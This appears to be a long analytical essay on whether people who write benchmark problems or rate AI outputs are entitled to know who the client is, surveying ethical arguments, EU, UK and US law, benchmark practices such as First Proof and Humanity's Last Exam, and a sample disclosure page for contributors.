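Advertisers in Britain must not mislead customers by leaving out important information. *Misleading by omission* bases its own proposal on this more familiar duty:

1. It is wrong to mislead people into agreeing to something, whether by lying or by staying silent.
2. Silence misleads people when they reasonably expect someone to know a fact and to mention it.
3. Some people reasonably expect this of those who recruit them.
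4. So a recruiter who knowingly disappoints that expectation wrongs them.

In the paper's main example, Sue joins a study of smoking and health because she wants to do good. The researchers don't tell her that the money comes from a tobacco company with a history of funding research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. She would never have joined if she had known.

Not every omission is misleading. A sentry misleads the soldiers he is guarding if he says nothing about an approaching enemy, because they are relying on him to raise the alarm. He doesn't mislead them by keeping quiet about wild game he sees, even if they would have liked to hunt it.

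The paper concludes that researchers have no general duty to tell participants who funds a study. The Declaration of Helsinki imposes this duty, but the paper calls it "neither ethically required, nor defensible". It tentatively proposes replacing it with a duty not to mislead, which ethics committees could apply case by case. Researchers who didn't mention funding from a university or a cancer charity, for example, would usually not mislead anyone.

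Even under this narrower duty, Epoch wronged many of the FrontierMath mathematicians, because its secrecy rules gave them good reason to expect a warning if an AI developer was going to receive their problems. Epoch deserves more blame if it kept quiet to stop them from leaving, but it misled them either way.

Katya, by contrast, knew that her managers were keeping something from her, because they referred openly to a client they would not name. She might have had good reason to resent this, but they did not mislead her about it.

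The argument's main weakness is that a vendor can satisfy the duty not to mislead by announcing that it never names clients, since nobody can then expect it to name them. One could reply that people are entitled to expect certain facts whatever the vendor announces, but that needs a separate argument about what they are owed. The duty therefore rules out open secrecy less clearly than it rules out what Epoch did.

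### Does it matter what a rater's judgement is for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a model's answers. It doesn't discuss what raters should know about the client, but the roles have different consequences for disclosure.

Some raters are hired to answer as the designers would if they had time. In an early RLHF project, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they were reluctant to keep raters who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. These raters need to know what the designers want, so hiding the immediate aim would defeat the purpose of hiring them. The designers can freely overrule the raters and remain responsible for the result, which may reduce the raters' complicity. But a rater who carries out someone else's wishes still has good reason to ask whose wishes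 they are.

Other raters supply evidence. A doctor might check whether a recommended dose is correct, or members of the public might say whether a joke would offend people in their community. A mathematician who writes a benchmark problem is in much the same position as the doctor. Her answer is right or wrong whoever is paying, so she can do the job without knowing who the client is. Any entitlement to know has to come from the arguments about choice, complicity, price or misleading silence. The doctor also needs to know how much others will rely on her, because she might refuse to approve a dose that patients would receive without any further check.

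In the third role, a representative group has some authority to decide how a model should behave. Coyne recommends this for political controversies and compares the group to a "mini-legislature". To decide meaningfully on the public's behalf, its members need to know that they are making a decision, which system it will affect, what it will change and whether the company can overrule them. If a company asked people which of two answers they preferred, then announced that the public had chosen its chatbot's politics, it would be claiming an approval that nobody had knowingly given.

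Few paid contributors have this kind of authority. According to Coyne, contributors have it only if they form a random or representative group and the company agrees to respect the group's decisions. For everyone else, their role affects what they need to know about the task more than it affects whether they should learn the client's name.

Raters often can't tell which role they have. OpenAI once asked raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, the instruction leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, their community's standards or their own. Explaining their role to raters would show them respect and probably improve the data.

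### Employees, unforeseen uses and unread forms

Most employees have no recognised right to know where their work ends up. A machinist who makes bolts may never learn whether they go into tractors or tanks, and Google kept its Dragonfly project secret from more than 99 per cent of its staff. It would be strange if someone hired for an afternoon had a right to more information than a permanent employee.

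This shows that contributors would be asking for something unusual, but not that giving it to them would be unfair. The Google employees thought they should have had the information too. Unlike many contributors, they also knew who employed them, could normally read most of the company's code, and in one case could question a vice-president about the project. Still, the comparison is a good reason to limit the duty. A client can name itself and its main purpose without tracing every product the work might influence.

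Another objection is that a client can't disclose uses it hasn't thought of yet. *Moore* suggests that the duty to disclose could begin when the client forms a plan. The court found no such duty when the hospital first took Moore's blood on 5 October 1976, because Moore had not alleged that anyone had plans for his cells by then. By the operation on 20 October, Golde allegedly did have plans and should have disclosed them. From 1979, when Golde began seeking a patent, he could no longer truthfully say that he had no financial interest.

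By the same reasoning, a recruiter should disclose its current plans each time it asks for work, and correct anything it has said that is no longer true. A client that wants to keep its options open can say "We may use or sell this for any purpose", which is vague but at least lets contributors know that they are giving up all control.

Resale raises the question of who should check what contributors knew. The Supreme Court of California didn't want every scientist who used a stored cell to have to investigate how it was obtained, since this could hold up valuable research, so it placed the duty on the doctor who asked for consent. Mosk replied that those who profited most might then escape responsibility. The same problem arises when developers buy ready-made data from a vendor. They may not have dealt with the contributors themselves. But unlike a scientist who gets cells from a public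 collection, they are paying a company that did, and they can ask it what it told the contributors.

A third objection is that people ignore disclosures. *Misleading by omission* quotes a small 1991 study that concluded financial information was generally of little or no importance to patients considering a medical trial. Later research suggests people may have become more interested in it. But people who want information don't necessarily use it to decide. A patient who has already agreed to take part may want to know who is paying because the doctor's openness is reassuring or shows respect.

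The objection is a good reason to keep disclosures short, but it only weakly supports leaving out the client's name. The few people who would refuse the work have a strong claim to know who it is for, even if everyone else skips that line. Chandler and Kapelner made sure workers noticed the purpose by requiring them to watch, before the first image, a video that mentioned tumours or cells 16 times. A vendor could achieve much the same by putting the client and purpose next to the pay.

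### What each reason for secrecy justifies

Clients have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret, but none of these reasons justifies hiding everything a contributor might want to know.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it doesn't justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Product plans, the full dataset and, on very large projects, perhaps the client's name | The type of client, the main purpose and whether anyone may resell the work |
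| Security | Methods of attack, details of operations and sometimes the agency's name | That the work is for defence, intelligence or the police |
| Leakage of test questions | Other people's problems and solutions | Who is paying, who owns the problems and who can see them |
| Bias in labels | The expected result, other people's ratings and which model wrote which answer | The risks of the task and the fact that the client is withholding something |

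Trade secrecy is easier to justify on large projects. An NDA lets a client sue someone who reveals its name, but competitors will still know the name. If each of 5,000 contributors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is over 99 per cent. With 60 mathematicians, it is about 6 per cent. Epoch and OpenAI therefore had a much weaker excuse for secrecy than a client that hires thousands of raters.

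On a very large project, a vendor could tell contributors that the client is an American AI developer and that the work will train a general chatbot. This would help someone who refuses military work, but not someone who objects only to OpenAI. The vendor could ask contributors which companies they won't work for and keep them off those companies' projects. It would have to ask about many companies at once to avoid revealing the client.

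People who are told about a project in confidence can decide whether to take part, but they can't warn anyone about what they have learned. One Google engineer asked a vice-president about Dragonfly and was told, in effect, that he would first have to promise to keep the answer secret. He refused and left the team. Such a condition may be reasonable for the details of a military operation, but it is harder to justify when a company simply wants to avoid a public argument.

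Keeping test questions secret doesn't require keeping the sponsor secret, because a model can't answer a problem by learning who paid for it. Epoch already had other mathematicians review the problems for errors, and that review could also catch a bad problem written deliberately by a mathematician who dislikes OpenAI.

Bias is a more serious concern when people give opinions. A rater who admires one company may favour its chatbot, so it makes sense to hide which model wrote which answer. If the client's name alone might influence the ratings, the vendor could reveal it afterwards and let people withdraw their work before the client uses it. For simpler tasks, explaining the purpose may carry little risk of bias. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, people who thought they were looking for tumours marked the cells about as accurately as people who didn't know what they were looking for.

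## What does the law already require contributors to be told?

No general law in the EU, Britain or the United States entitles contributors to know whose AI they are working on. Someone who wants the client's name has to rely on laws with other aims, mainly protecting personal data and agency workers. A freelance rater in Germany can often get the name this way, but a mathematician who writes benchmark problems may not be able to, even in Germany, because the law deals more with information about her than with her work.

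### Asking where personal data went

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person (Article 4), whether or not that person is an employee. It also binds companies outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour there (Article 3), such as a San Francisco vendor that logs a Berlin freelancer's screen.

The main duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from someone must tell them at the time who it is, what it will use the data for, and who the recipients or "categories of recipients" are. A vendor can therefore tell applicants that it shares their video interviews with "AI developers" without naming them. But if the client decides why and how the vendor should record people's voices, the client may also be a controller, and contributors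 should then learn its name before the recording starts.

Article 14 applies to a controller that gets a person's data from someone else. A client that receives a rater's profile from a vendor, and decides what to do with it, must contact the rater within a month and identify itself, unless an exception applies, for example because this would take disproportionate effort.

Under Article 15, people can also ask a controller who has received their data. In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), case C-154/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how precise the answer must be. In 2019 a man identified as RW asked Austria's postal company who had received his data. It replied that it offered personal data to trading partners for marketing. During the lawsuit it added that these partners included mail-order firms, charities and political parties, but it still did not name any of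 them. Two Austrian courts accepted this because Article 15 refers to "recipients or categories of recipient".

The EU Court ruled that the person asking can choose to get names, in which case the controller must give him the "actual identity" of everyone who has received or will receive his data. Without their identities, he could not check that the recipients were authorised to have the data, or effectively use his rights to have it corrected or erased.

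The Court allowed two exceptions. A controller may disclose only the categories of recipients if it can't identify the specific recipients, in particular because they are not yet known, or if it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A vendor that records voices for a ready-made dataset could use the first exception until it finds a buyer, but a contributor could ask again later.

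A vendor might also argue that its client's name is a trade secret. The GDPR's preamble says that access should not harm trade secrets, but also that protecting them should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The ruling leaves some room for the vendor's argument, because the postal company's customers had not asked for anonymity, whereas AI developers do.

The controller must normally answer for free but has a month to do so (Article 12), and a project as short as Katya's would be over by then. An applicant who has already recorded a video interview can ask before accepting a job, if the offer stays open until the answer arrives.

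People can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, and claim compensation for damage (Articles 77, 79 and 82). Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 83). In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. That case did not concern hidden recipients.

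### Does data protection law cover a mathematics problem?

A rater's CV, country and test scores are clearly information about her, and a recording of her voice may identify her even without her name. Her ratings are less obviously about her, because they describe a chatbot's answers.

The closest guide is the EU Court's ruling in *Nowak* (2017), about a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his failed exam. The Court held that his answers were his personal data because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. The examiner's comments were also information about the trainee, and could also be information about the examiner. Someone who criticises a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as that examiner. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court added that a personal opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it.

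But the Court also said in *Nowak* that the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data. A mathematician who writes problems for a benchmark is setting the questions, and her problems contain information about mathematics, not about her. Her solutions are more like the accountant's answers, especially if the vendor uses them to decide whether to hire her again. Still, a vendor that sends the client only the mathematics, with nothing to connect it to her, can argue that the client received no personal data. If that argument succeeds, Article 15 would not help her learn who has the mathematics, which is the most valuable part of her work.

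A vendor that replaces contributors' names with codes may still have to tell them who receives their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU body had passed people's comments to a consultancy under code numbers. The Court ruled that the body's duty to tell those people about the recipient depended on whether the body itself could identify them, not whether the consultancy could. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the same reasoning should apply to a vendor that sends ratings marked "worker 4071" to a client and keeps the list of names.

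### Agency workers

Labour law is more direct. Under Article 4 of the EU's Directive 2019/1152 on working conditions, employers must tell temporary agency workers the identity of the "user undertaking", the company they are sent to work for, as soon as it is known, and Article 5 requires this within one month of the first working day. German law is stricter and requires the agency to give the worker the company's name and address before each assignment (section 11 of the Arbeitnehmerüberlassungsgesetz, the law on agency work).

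These rules protect only employees who work under the user company's supervision and direction. A vendor can argue that it supervises the work itself and sells finished data. That is a fair description if its own managers set the tasks and check the results, but less convincing if the client's engineers write the instructions, give daily feedback and decide who stays.

Britain's Conduct of Employment Agencies and Employment Businesses Regulations 2003 have a similar limit but also cover some freelancers. Before supplying someone, an agency must find out the hirer's identity, the type of work and any health and safety risks the hirer knows about (regulation 18). It must pass this on when it offers the person the position (regulation 21). For a job reading descriptions of child abuse, the information about risks could matter more than the hirer's name. Breaking the rules is a criminal offence,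 and people can sue for any damage this causes them.

Some American states have similar laws, but few AI contributors would benefit from them. Massachusetts requires staffing agencies to name the worksite employer (chapter 149, section 159C), but excludes professional employees. New Jersey's Temporary Workers' Bill of Rights of 2023 also requires agencies to name the client, but only for listed occupations such as cleaning, construction and food preparation.

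Section 2810.5 of California's Labor Code requires a "temporary services employer" to give new employees the name, address and telephone number of the company they will perform work for. The rule excludes employees who are exempt from overtime pay, which would leave out many well-paid experts. It also excludes independent contractors, so the outcome of a dispute about employment status, like the one in the 2025 lawsuit against Surge AI, can also determine whether someone is entitled to know the client's name.

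### Platform workers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, defines a platform in a way that fits many data vendors, although most debate about it concerns delivery riders and drivers. A platform provides a service at least partly online, at a customer's request, by organising paid work by individuals, and it uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them (Article 2). Mercor's AI interviews and monitoring software would count as such systems. The directive applies to work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, and its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed (Article 1).

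By the first working day, a platform must tell people what its software monitors and why, and which recipients or categories of recipient get the resulting personal data, including companies in the same group (Article 9). A labeller on Remotasks could have learned about Scale AI from that last detail. Before recruitment begins, the platform must tell applicants about any software the process uses. If it suspends someone's account or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect (Article 11).

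None of this requires the platform to name the client or explain what a task is for. Article 17 requires platforms to disclose the intermediaries they have contracts with, but only to the authorities and workers' representatives. An intermediary is a firm between the platform and the worker, so this disclosure does not cover the client.

Other provisions could help indirectly. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, that person must be presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Article 5). Courts must be able to order platforms to hand over confidential evidence (Article 21). Data protection authorities enforce the rules on automated management in data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum (Article 24).

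Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law (Article 29), and almost all were late. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. By the deadline, four countries had adopted the laws, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Germany's labour ministry said it was still consulting internally and would present a draft soon (Politikexpress, *Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern*, 2026).

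The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, so a freelancer generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law implementing it. Courts should still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, also finished negotiating a treaty on platform work in June 2026. The treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026), covers workers regardless of employment status (Article 1), though countries may exclude limited categories of them (Article 2). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026 for digital workers* lists data work among the jobs the treaty addresses.

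Under the convention, platforms must tell workers before hiring them about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work (Article 13). Workers should also get clear information about their pay (Article 11) and terms (Article 18), and be able to request their personal data (Article 16). The text does not mention the client's identity. Article 24 requires countries to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", which vendors would probably say includes client lists.

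The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification (Article 27). So it can't bind any country before June 2027.

### When does silence become deception?

A contributor with no right to the client's name may still have a claim if the recruiter misled her about it. In English law, silence alone is usually not a misrepresentation, but a half-truth can be, and so can a statement that stops being true before the contract is signed. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice said it earned about £2,000 a year. By the time the buyers signed, he had been ill and most of his patients had left. The buyers could cancel the sale because he had not corrected his statement.

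Under German law, people who entered a contract because of deliberate deception can cancel it within a year of discovering the deception (sections 123 and 124 of the Civil Code). Silence counts as deception if good faith required the other party to speak.

In California, deceit includes hiding a fact while giving other information that is likely to mislead without it (Civil Code section 1710). A state appeal court explained in *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997) that one side of a deal can have a duty to disclose an important fact if it alone knows the fact, actively conceals it or discloses only some of the facts. The two sides don't need a special relationship of trust, such as the one between John Moore and his doctor.

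Katya would have trouble using any of these rules, because her managers openly withheld the client's name. A FrontierMath mathematician would have a better argument, since Epoch's secrecy rules could count as a half-truth. To win a fraud claim in California, the mathematician would still have to prove that Epoch intended to mislead her, that she relied on what she was told and that she suffered a loss. If she would have written the same problem for the same fee anyway, she probably has no claim for damages.

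In January 2025, a group of contributors sued Scale AI in California over undisclosed risks. They alleged that they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and child abuse, and that the company had misled them about the nature of the job when it hired them.

### What an NDA cannot forbid

An NDA can lawfully stop a contributor from telling a newspaper who the client is, but she can still ask the vendor to tell her who received her personal data, because the GDPR gives her that right and asking reveals nothing. There are also limits on how far an NDA can restrict what she tells the authorities, her colleagues or a lawyer.

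The EU's whistleblower directive, 2019/1937, protects employees, self-employed people and those who work for contractors and suppliers (Article 4). Someone who properly reports a breach of certain EU laws, including those on data protection and product safety, is not liable for breaking an NDA if she had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary (Article 21). But working for an army is not a breach of EU law, so the directive does not protect a contributor who merely objects to the client.

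The US Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets contractors disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833). A company that leaves this exception out of its contracts can still sue over a leak, but it loses the right to extra damages and legal costs.

In the United States, federal labour law protects employees who discuss their pay and conditions with one another, but not independent contractors. California's Labor Code likewise forbids employers to make employees keep their wages or working conditions secret (sections 232 and 232.5). Under Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive, platforms must give everyone who works through them, including the self-employed, a way to contact one another privately, and must not monitor what they write. This would make it easier to compare clues about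 a client, though the directive has no provision on whether an NDA could still forbid it.

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code (sections 1107 to 1107.2). They protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee of the developer who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors, so a red-teamer who is freelance or employed by a vendor is excluded even if she does that work.

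Even covered employees are protected only when they report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors who helped assess such risks.

### What developers must publish

Two laws require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which contributors can read after they finish the work. California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to disclose, among other things, where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it and whether it contains personal information, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The statute defines training to include testing and fine-tuning a model (Civil Code section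 3110), so developers may also have to cover problems they use only for their own tests. The law sets no penalty of its own.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101).

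A contributor will rarely find her own project in either kind of summary. A summary might say that a company licensed expert-written data, but someone who worked for an unnamed client through Mercor could not tell whether that included her work. Shen and colleagues also list facts that a developer could disclose about its data suppliers, such as which vendors it used, what the contracts allow, and who labelled the data and for how much, but they don't connect any of these three to an existing law.

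Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily check such summaries, and that complaints may have to come from data workers or vendors who know that something is wrong. A worker could complain only if she knew which developer had her data.

### The same project in Berlin and Los Angeles

Suppose a large San Francisco vendor hires two freelancers, one in Berlin and one in Los Angeles, to help improve a voice assistant for an unnamed client. The freelancers record spoken questions, rate the assistant's answers and install software that logs their screens. The vendor sends their recordings and ratings to the client, labelled with code numbers.

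The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers the Los Angeles freelancer, since it protects residents of the state whether they are customers, employees or contractors. It is much weaker than the GDPR on the client's name:

| What they want to know | Freelancer in Berlin | Freelancer in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who the client is, before starting | Yes, if the client is a controller of the recordings; otherwise perhaps only "AI developers" (GDPR Article 13) | No |
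| Who the client is, on request | Yes, normally within a month (GDPR Articles 12 and 15) | Only the categories of companies that received the data, normally within 45 days (CCPA sections 1798.110 and 1798.130) |
| What the vendor will use their personal data for | Yes, when it collects the data and before any new use (GDPR Article 13) | Yes, when it collects the data or earlier (CCPA section 1798.100) |
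| What the monitoring software records | The personal data it collects (GDPR Article 15); more detail once Germany implements the Platform Work Directive | The categories of data it collects, and the data itself on request (CCPA sections 1798.100 and 1798.110) |
| How much the client pays the vendor | No | No |
| Whether their work made the assistant more capable | No | No |

If the Berlin freelancer learns who the client is and objects, she may be able to have her recordings erased, for example if she withdraws her earlier consent to their use (GDPR Article 17). The vendor must normally tell the client about the erasure (Article 19), but the client may not have to retrain an assistant already trained on her recordings. The Los Angeles freelancer can also ask the vendor to delete information it collected from her, but the CCPA has more exceptions, and she would be asking without knowing who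 the client was.

A freelance rater's best chance of getting the client's name may be to show that she is legally an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things, one of which is that the work falls outside its usual business (Labor Code section 2775). A vendor whose business is selling ratings will find that hard to prove. If the vendor also counts as a temporary services employer, it should have given her the client's name when it hired her.

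The Berlin freelancer could make a similar argument, but until Germany implements the Platform Work Directive, she would generally have to prove that she was an employee. To use the German rule on agency workers, she would also have to show that the client directed her work, which is difficult when she doesn't know who the client is. Asking the vendor under Article 15 first would be easier.

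## What would adequate disclosure contain, and who provides it?

Where contributors have no legal right to an answer, they depend on what organisers choose to tell them. Some benchmark makers now tell contributors a lot without spoiling the test.

### How First Proof changed as it grew

First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research problems, began without a client. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. The paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody funded the project's design or implementation. None of them worked for or advised an AI company during the project, and they promised not to while contributing.

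The mathematicians also explained who might have seen the questions early. When they tested the questions on Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, they turned off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations. Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and the mathematicians understood the terms to let each company keep some chats longer. A vendor that promises only that "your question will stay private" doesn't tell contributors which companies might keep their question or for how long.

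The second round involved more people, so the organisers set conditions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors had to confirm that they would do no work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They could not discuss their problems with an AI system before publication, except through a service where the model's developer kept no data. The organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary tests because it wasn't available on those terms. On 10 June they published the problems, the human and AI solutions, and the referees' reports.

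By then First Proof had asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it might test, and had received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. It spent the money on creating problems and assessing solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee, and used none of it to pay its editors or directors.

When First Proof announced the results of its third round in October, it also listed Google.org and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among its supporters. A mathematician who was happy with the first round might have refused to join the third because of this funding. A contributor who won't take military money needed to know about DARPA's support in August, when the organisers began collecting problems.

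First Proof is no longer financially independent of AI companies, and it tests its donors' products. Anthropic supplied one of the five systems in the third round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was another. But the donors don't get the private access that OpenAI had to FrontierMath. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives everyone the solutions, referees' reports and logs, and the referees didn't know which system had written which answer. A donor would find it hard to influence the scores or get a head start on the problems.

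Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the second round's contributors debated whether they should get paid. Mathematicians usually share problems for free, but a business would pay for this "incredibly valuable" data. Gilbert also wasn't sure whether contributors were allowed to reveal whether the organisers had selected their problems. The project published nearly everything, but it still needed a sentence telling contributors what they could say.

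### Benchmarks with a named company behind them

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, named a company from the start. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the vendor Scale AI invited experts to submit questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50, $500 for each of the next 500, and the chance to co-author the paper. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The organisers published these questions and kept a separate private set to check whether models had merely memorised the public ones.

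Contributors could find out that Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, but they could not have known that Meta would agree to buy almost half of the company the following year. Disclosing a sponsor's name may therefore not be enough if the sponsor's ownership changes while it still holds private questions.

OpenAI commissioned GDPval under its own name. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private. Readers of the paper know who ordered the work, but that doesn't prove the professionals knew when they started.

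The table compares public information about the three benchmarks with the five things a contributor may want to know.

| | First Proof, second round | Humanity's Last Exam | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic, OpenAI and foundations | The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised it | OpenAI |
| Who gets access | Everyone, on publication | Everyone, except to the private set | OpenAI has every task; everyone has 220 |
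| What the work is for | A public test of AI at research mathematics | A public test of expert knowledge | A test of AI at professional tasks |
| Whether it makes AI more capable | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast |
| Risks to contributors | Early leaks, which the rules on AI use were meant to prevent | Little public detail | Little public detail |

None of the three forecasts how much its questions will help AI developers, but their formats give some indication. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues note that FrontierMath's short final answers make it suitable for reinforcement learning because a computer can check them. First Proof asks for proofs, which its organisers still need human experts to grade. A mathematician who wants to inform the public without supplying convenient training material might prefer First Proof, although developers can study its problems once they are published.

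### Guidance for companies that hire annotators

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy annotation. Under the guidelines, these companies should pay workers more than the local living wage, run a pilot, choose people suited to the task, test the instructions and give workers a regular way to communicate. DeepMind applied the guidelines and described its experience in a case study with the Partnership. In 2024 the Partnership added guidance on dealing with vendors and a template for companies to publish their practices.

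These steps would have helped many of the workers at Sama and on open platforms. But a company could pay well, write clear instructions and answer questions promptly while using a vendor to hide its name. Few companies may be taking even these steps. Shen and colleagues cite the Partnership's template when they observe that protections for data workers have rarely been adopted.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to what contributors want to know. It lists questions for researchers to answer when they document a dataset, including whether they told annotators how they would release the data, whether they will tell annotators about later changes, and whether annotators can withdraw their work.

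The answers are mainly for people who use the dataset, and researchers may write them after the annotators have left. Answering the same questions before recruitment would take little extra effort and would force researchers to decide, for example, whether they can remove one person's labels from a published file.

### What AI companies publish about data workers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* roughly indicates how much developers disclose about this work. In the first edition, published in 2023, the researchers found all ten companies opaque about data labour. Disclosure improved in 2024, partly because several companies said they had used no human labour to create their training data.

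The researchers rewrote most of the index for 2025. The first two editions had a separate group of indicators for data labour. The 2025 edition has only three indicators on human-made data, within a larger group.

Two of the changes make the index less useful to expert contributors. It now asks only about a company's five largest sources of human-made data by volume. This spares companies from listing hundreds of small suppliers, but a set of 200 chemistry questions would be too small to be listed, however much it improved the model.

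The other change lets a developer earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. The researchers also generally award the point if a developer clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure. That is fair to a developer whose supplier won't cooperate, but it could also benefit one that agreed to the secrecy.

The average overall score fell from 58 to about 41 out of 100. Companies satisfied an average of 9.2 of the 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, including data, labour and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied three at most. Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none, including those on data workers.

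IBM satisfied all 34, which shows that a company can publish this kind of information and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask harder questions about data than someone using a free chatbot.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks of industry

Mathematicians have begun to set out their own terms for working with AI companies. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands. A working group of 16 wrote it, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

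The working group recognises that many mathematicians didn't expect companies to build their work into systems used for purposes they find deeply troubling. It calls on companies to respect the freedom of employees and contributors "to speak openly about corporate policies and priorities". It also wants mathematical organisations to give researchers working with industry access to lawyers and to help develop codes of professional practice. Nobody should use mathematicians' material as training data without consent.

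A right to speak would be valuable to someone under a broad NDA. A mathematician could, for instance, criticise OpenAI's military contracts without revealing the problems she wrote for it. But she can only do this if she knows she is working for OpenAI.

The Declaration doesn't specifically require companies to tell contributors who is funding a project, who will own the result or who can see it. Its closest requirement is a general one, that joint projects meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another. Those standards arguably include naming a funder, but a company could sign up to the Declaration and disagree. The working group is much more specific about what mathematicians should disclose, and says each paper should have a section on the AI tools they used.

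The codes of practice that the working group proposes could easily fix this. A mathematical society could tell its members not to accept a commission until they receive written answers about funding, ownership and access.

### A disclosure for 200 chemistry questions

Suppose an AI developer, Company A, wants 200 difficult chemistry questions to evaluate its models. It hires Vendor B, which recruits 40 chemists to write five questions each. Before they agree, each chemist could receive this page:

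| Item | What the chemist reads |
|---|---|
| Pay | $600 for each accepted question and solution. |
| Client and funder | Company A, a developer of general-purpose AI models, is paying for the whole project. Its customers include businesses, governments and armed forces. |
| Ownership | Company A will own your questions and solutions. You may publish your own from 1 January 2029. |
| Access | Company A will receive 150 questions with solutions. Vendor B will keep the other 50, chosen at random, and test Company A's models on them through a service that stores no data. Two other chemists will check each question. |
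| Permitted uses | Company A may score finished and unfinished models on its 150 questions and use the scores to choose between them. This may make its models more capable. It may not train a model on the questions, the solutions or rewritten versions, and it may not sell them. |
| Changed use | Company A must ask you before it uses your work in a new way or shares it with anyone else. If you don't reply within 30 days, it must treat this as a refusal. |
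| Withdrawal | You may withdraw a question before delivery on 1 April 2027 and keep half the fee. After that, Company A will delete it within 30 days of your request, but can't undo decisions it has already based on the scores. |
| Risks | Vendor B will store your CV and bank details, and a breach could expose them. It won't send them to Company A. Don't include instructions for making weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. |
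| What we withhold | You won't see other authors' questions before 2029 or learn which unreleased models Company A tests. |
| What you must keep secret | Don't reveal Company A's name before 31 December 2027, or your questions before 2029. You may discuss both at any time with the other authors, a lawyer, a doctor or the authorities. |
| If Company A breaks these terms | It must tell every author within 14 days and pay $3,000 for each question affected, to the person who wrote it. You can enforce this yourself. |

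Company A has to supply most of this, because only Company A knows its plans. Vendor B should add the pay and the risks, and send the page to every chemist before they start. If Vendor B uses another recruiter, that recruiter should pass the page on unchanged. A named manager at Company A should sign the page, so that nobody can later blame a misunderstanding between the two firms. If someone else is funding the project, Company A should name them.

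The page names Company A because only 40 people will read it. A client with thousands of contributors might give its category and main purpose instead of its name, and say whether its customers include armies or the police. It should still set a date for revealing its name, and that date should come before delivery so that contributors learn who the client is before it has their work.

According to the page, Company A may use the scores to improve its models, but there is no estimate of how much they would improve. A chemist can refuse if they object to this use, or accept if they object only to direct training.

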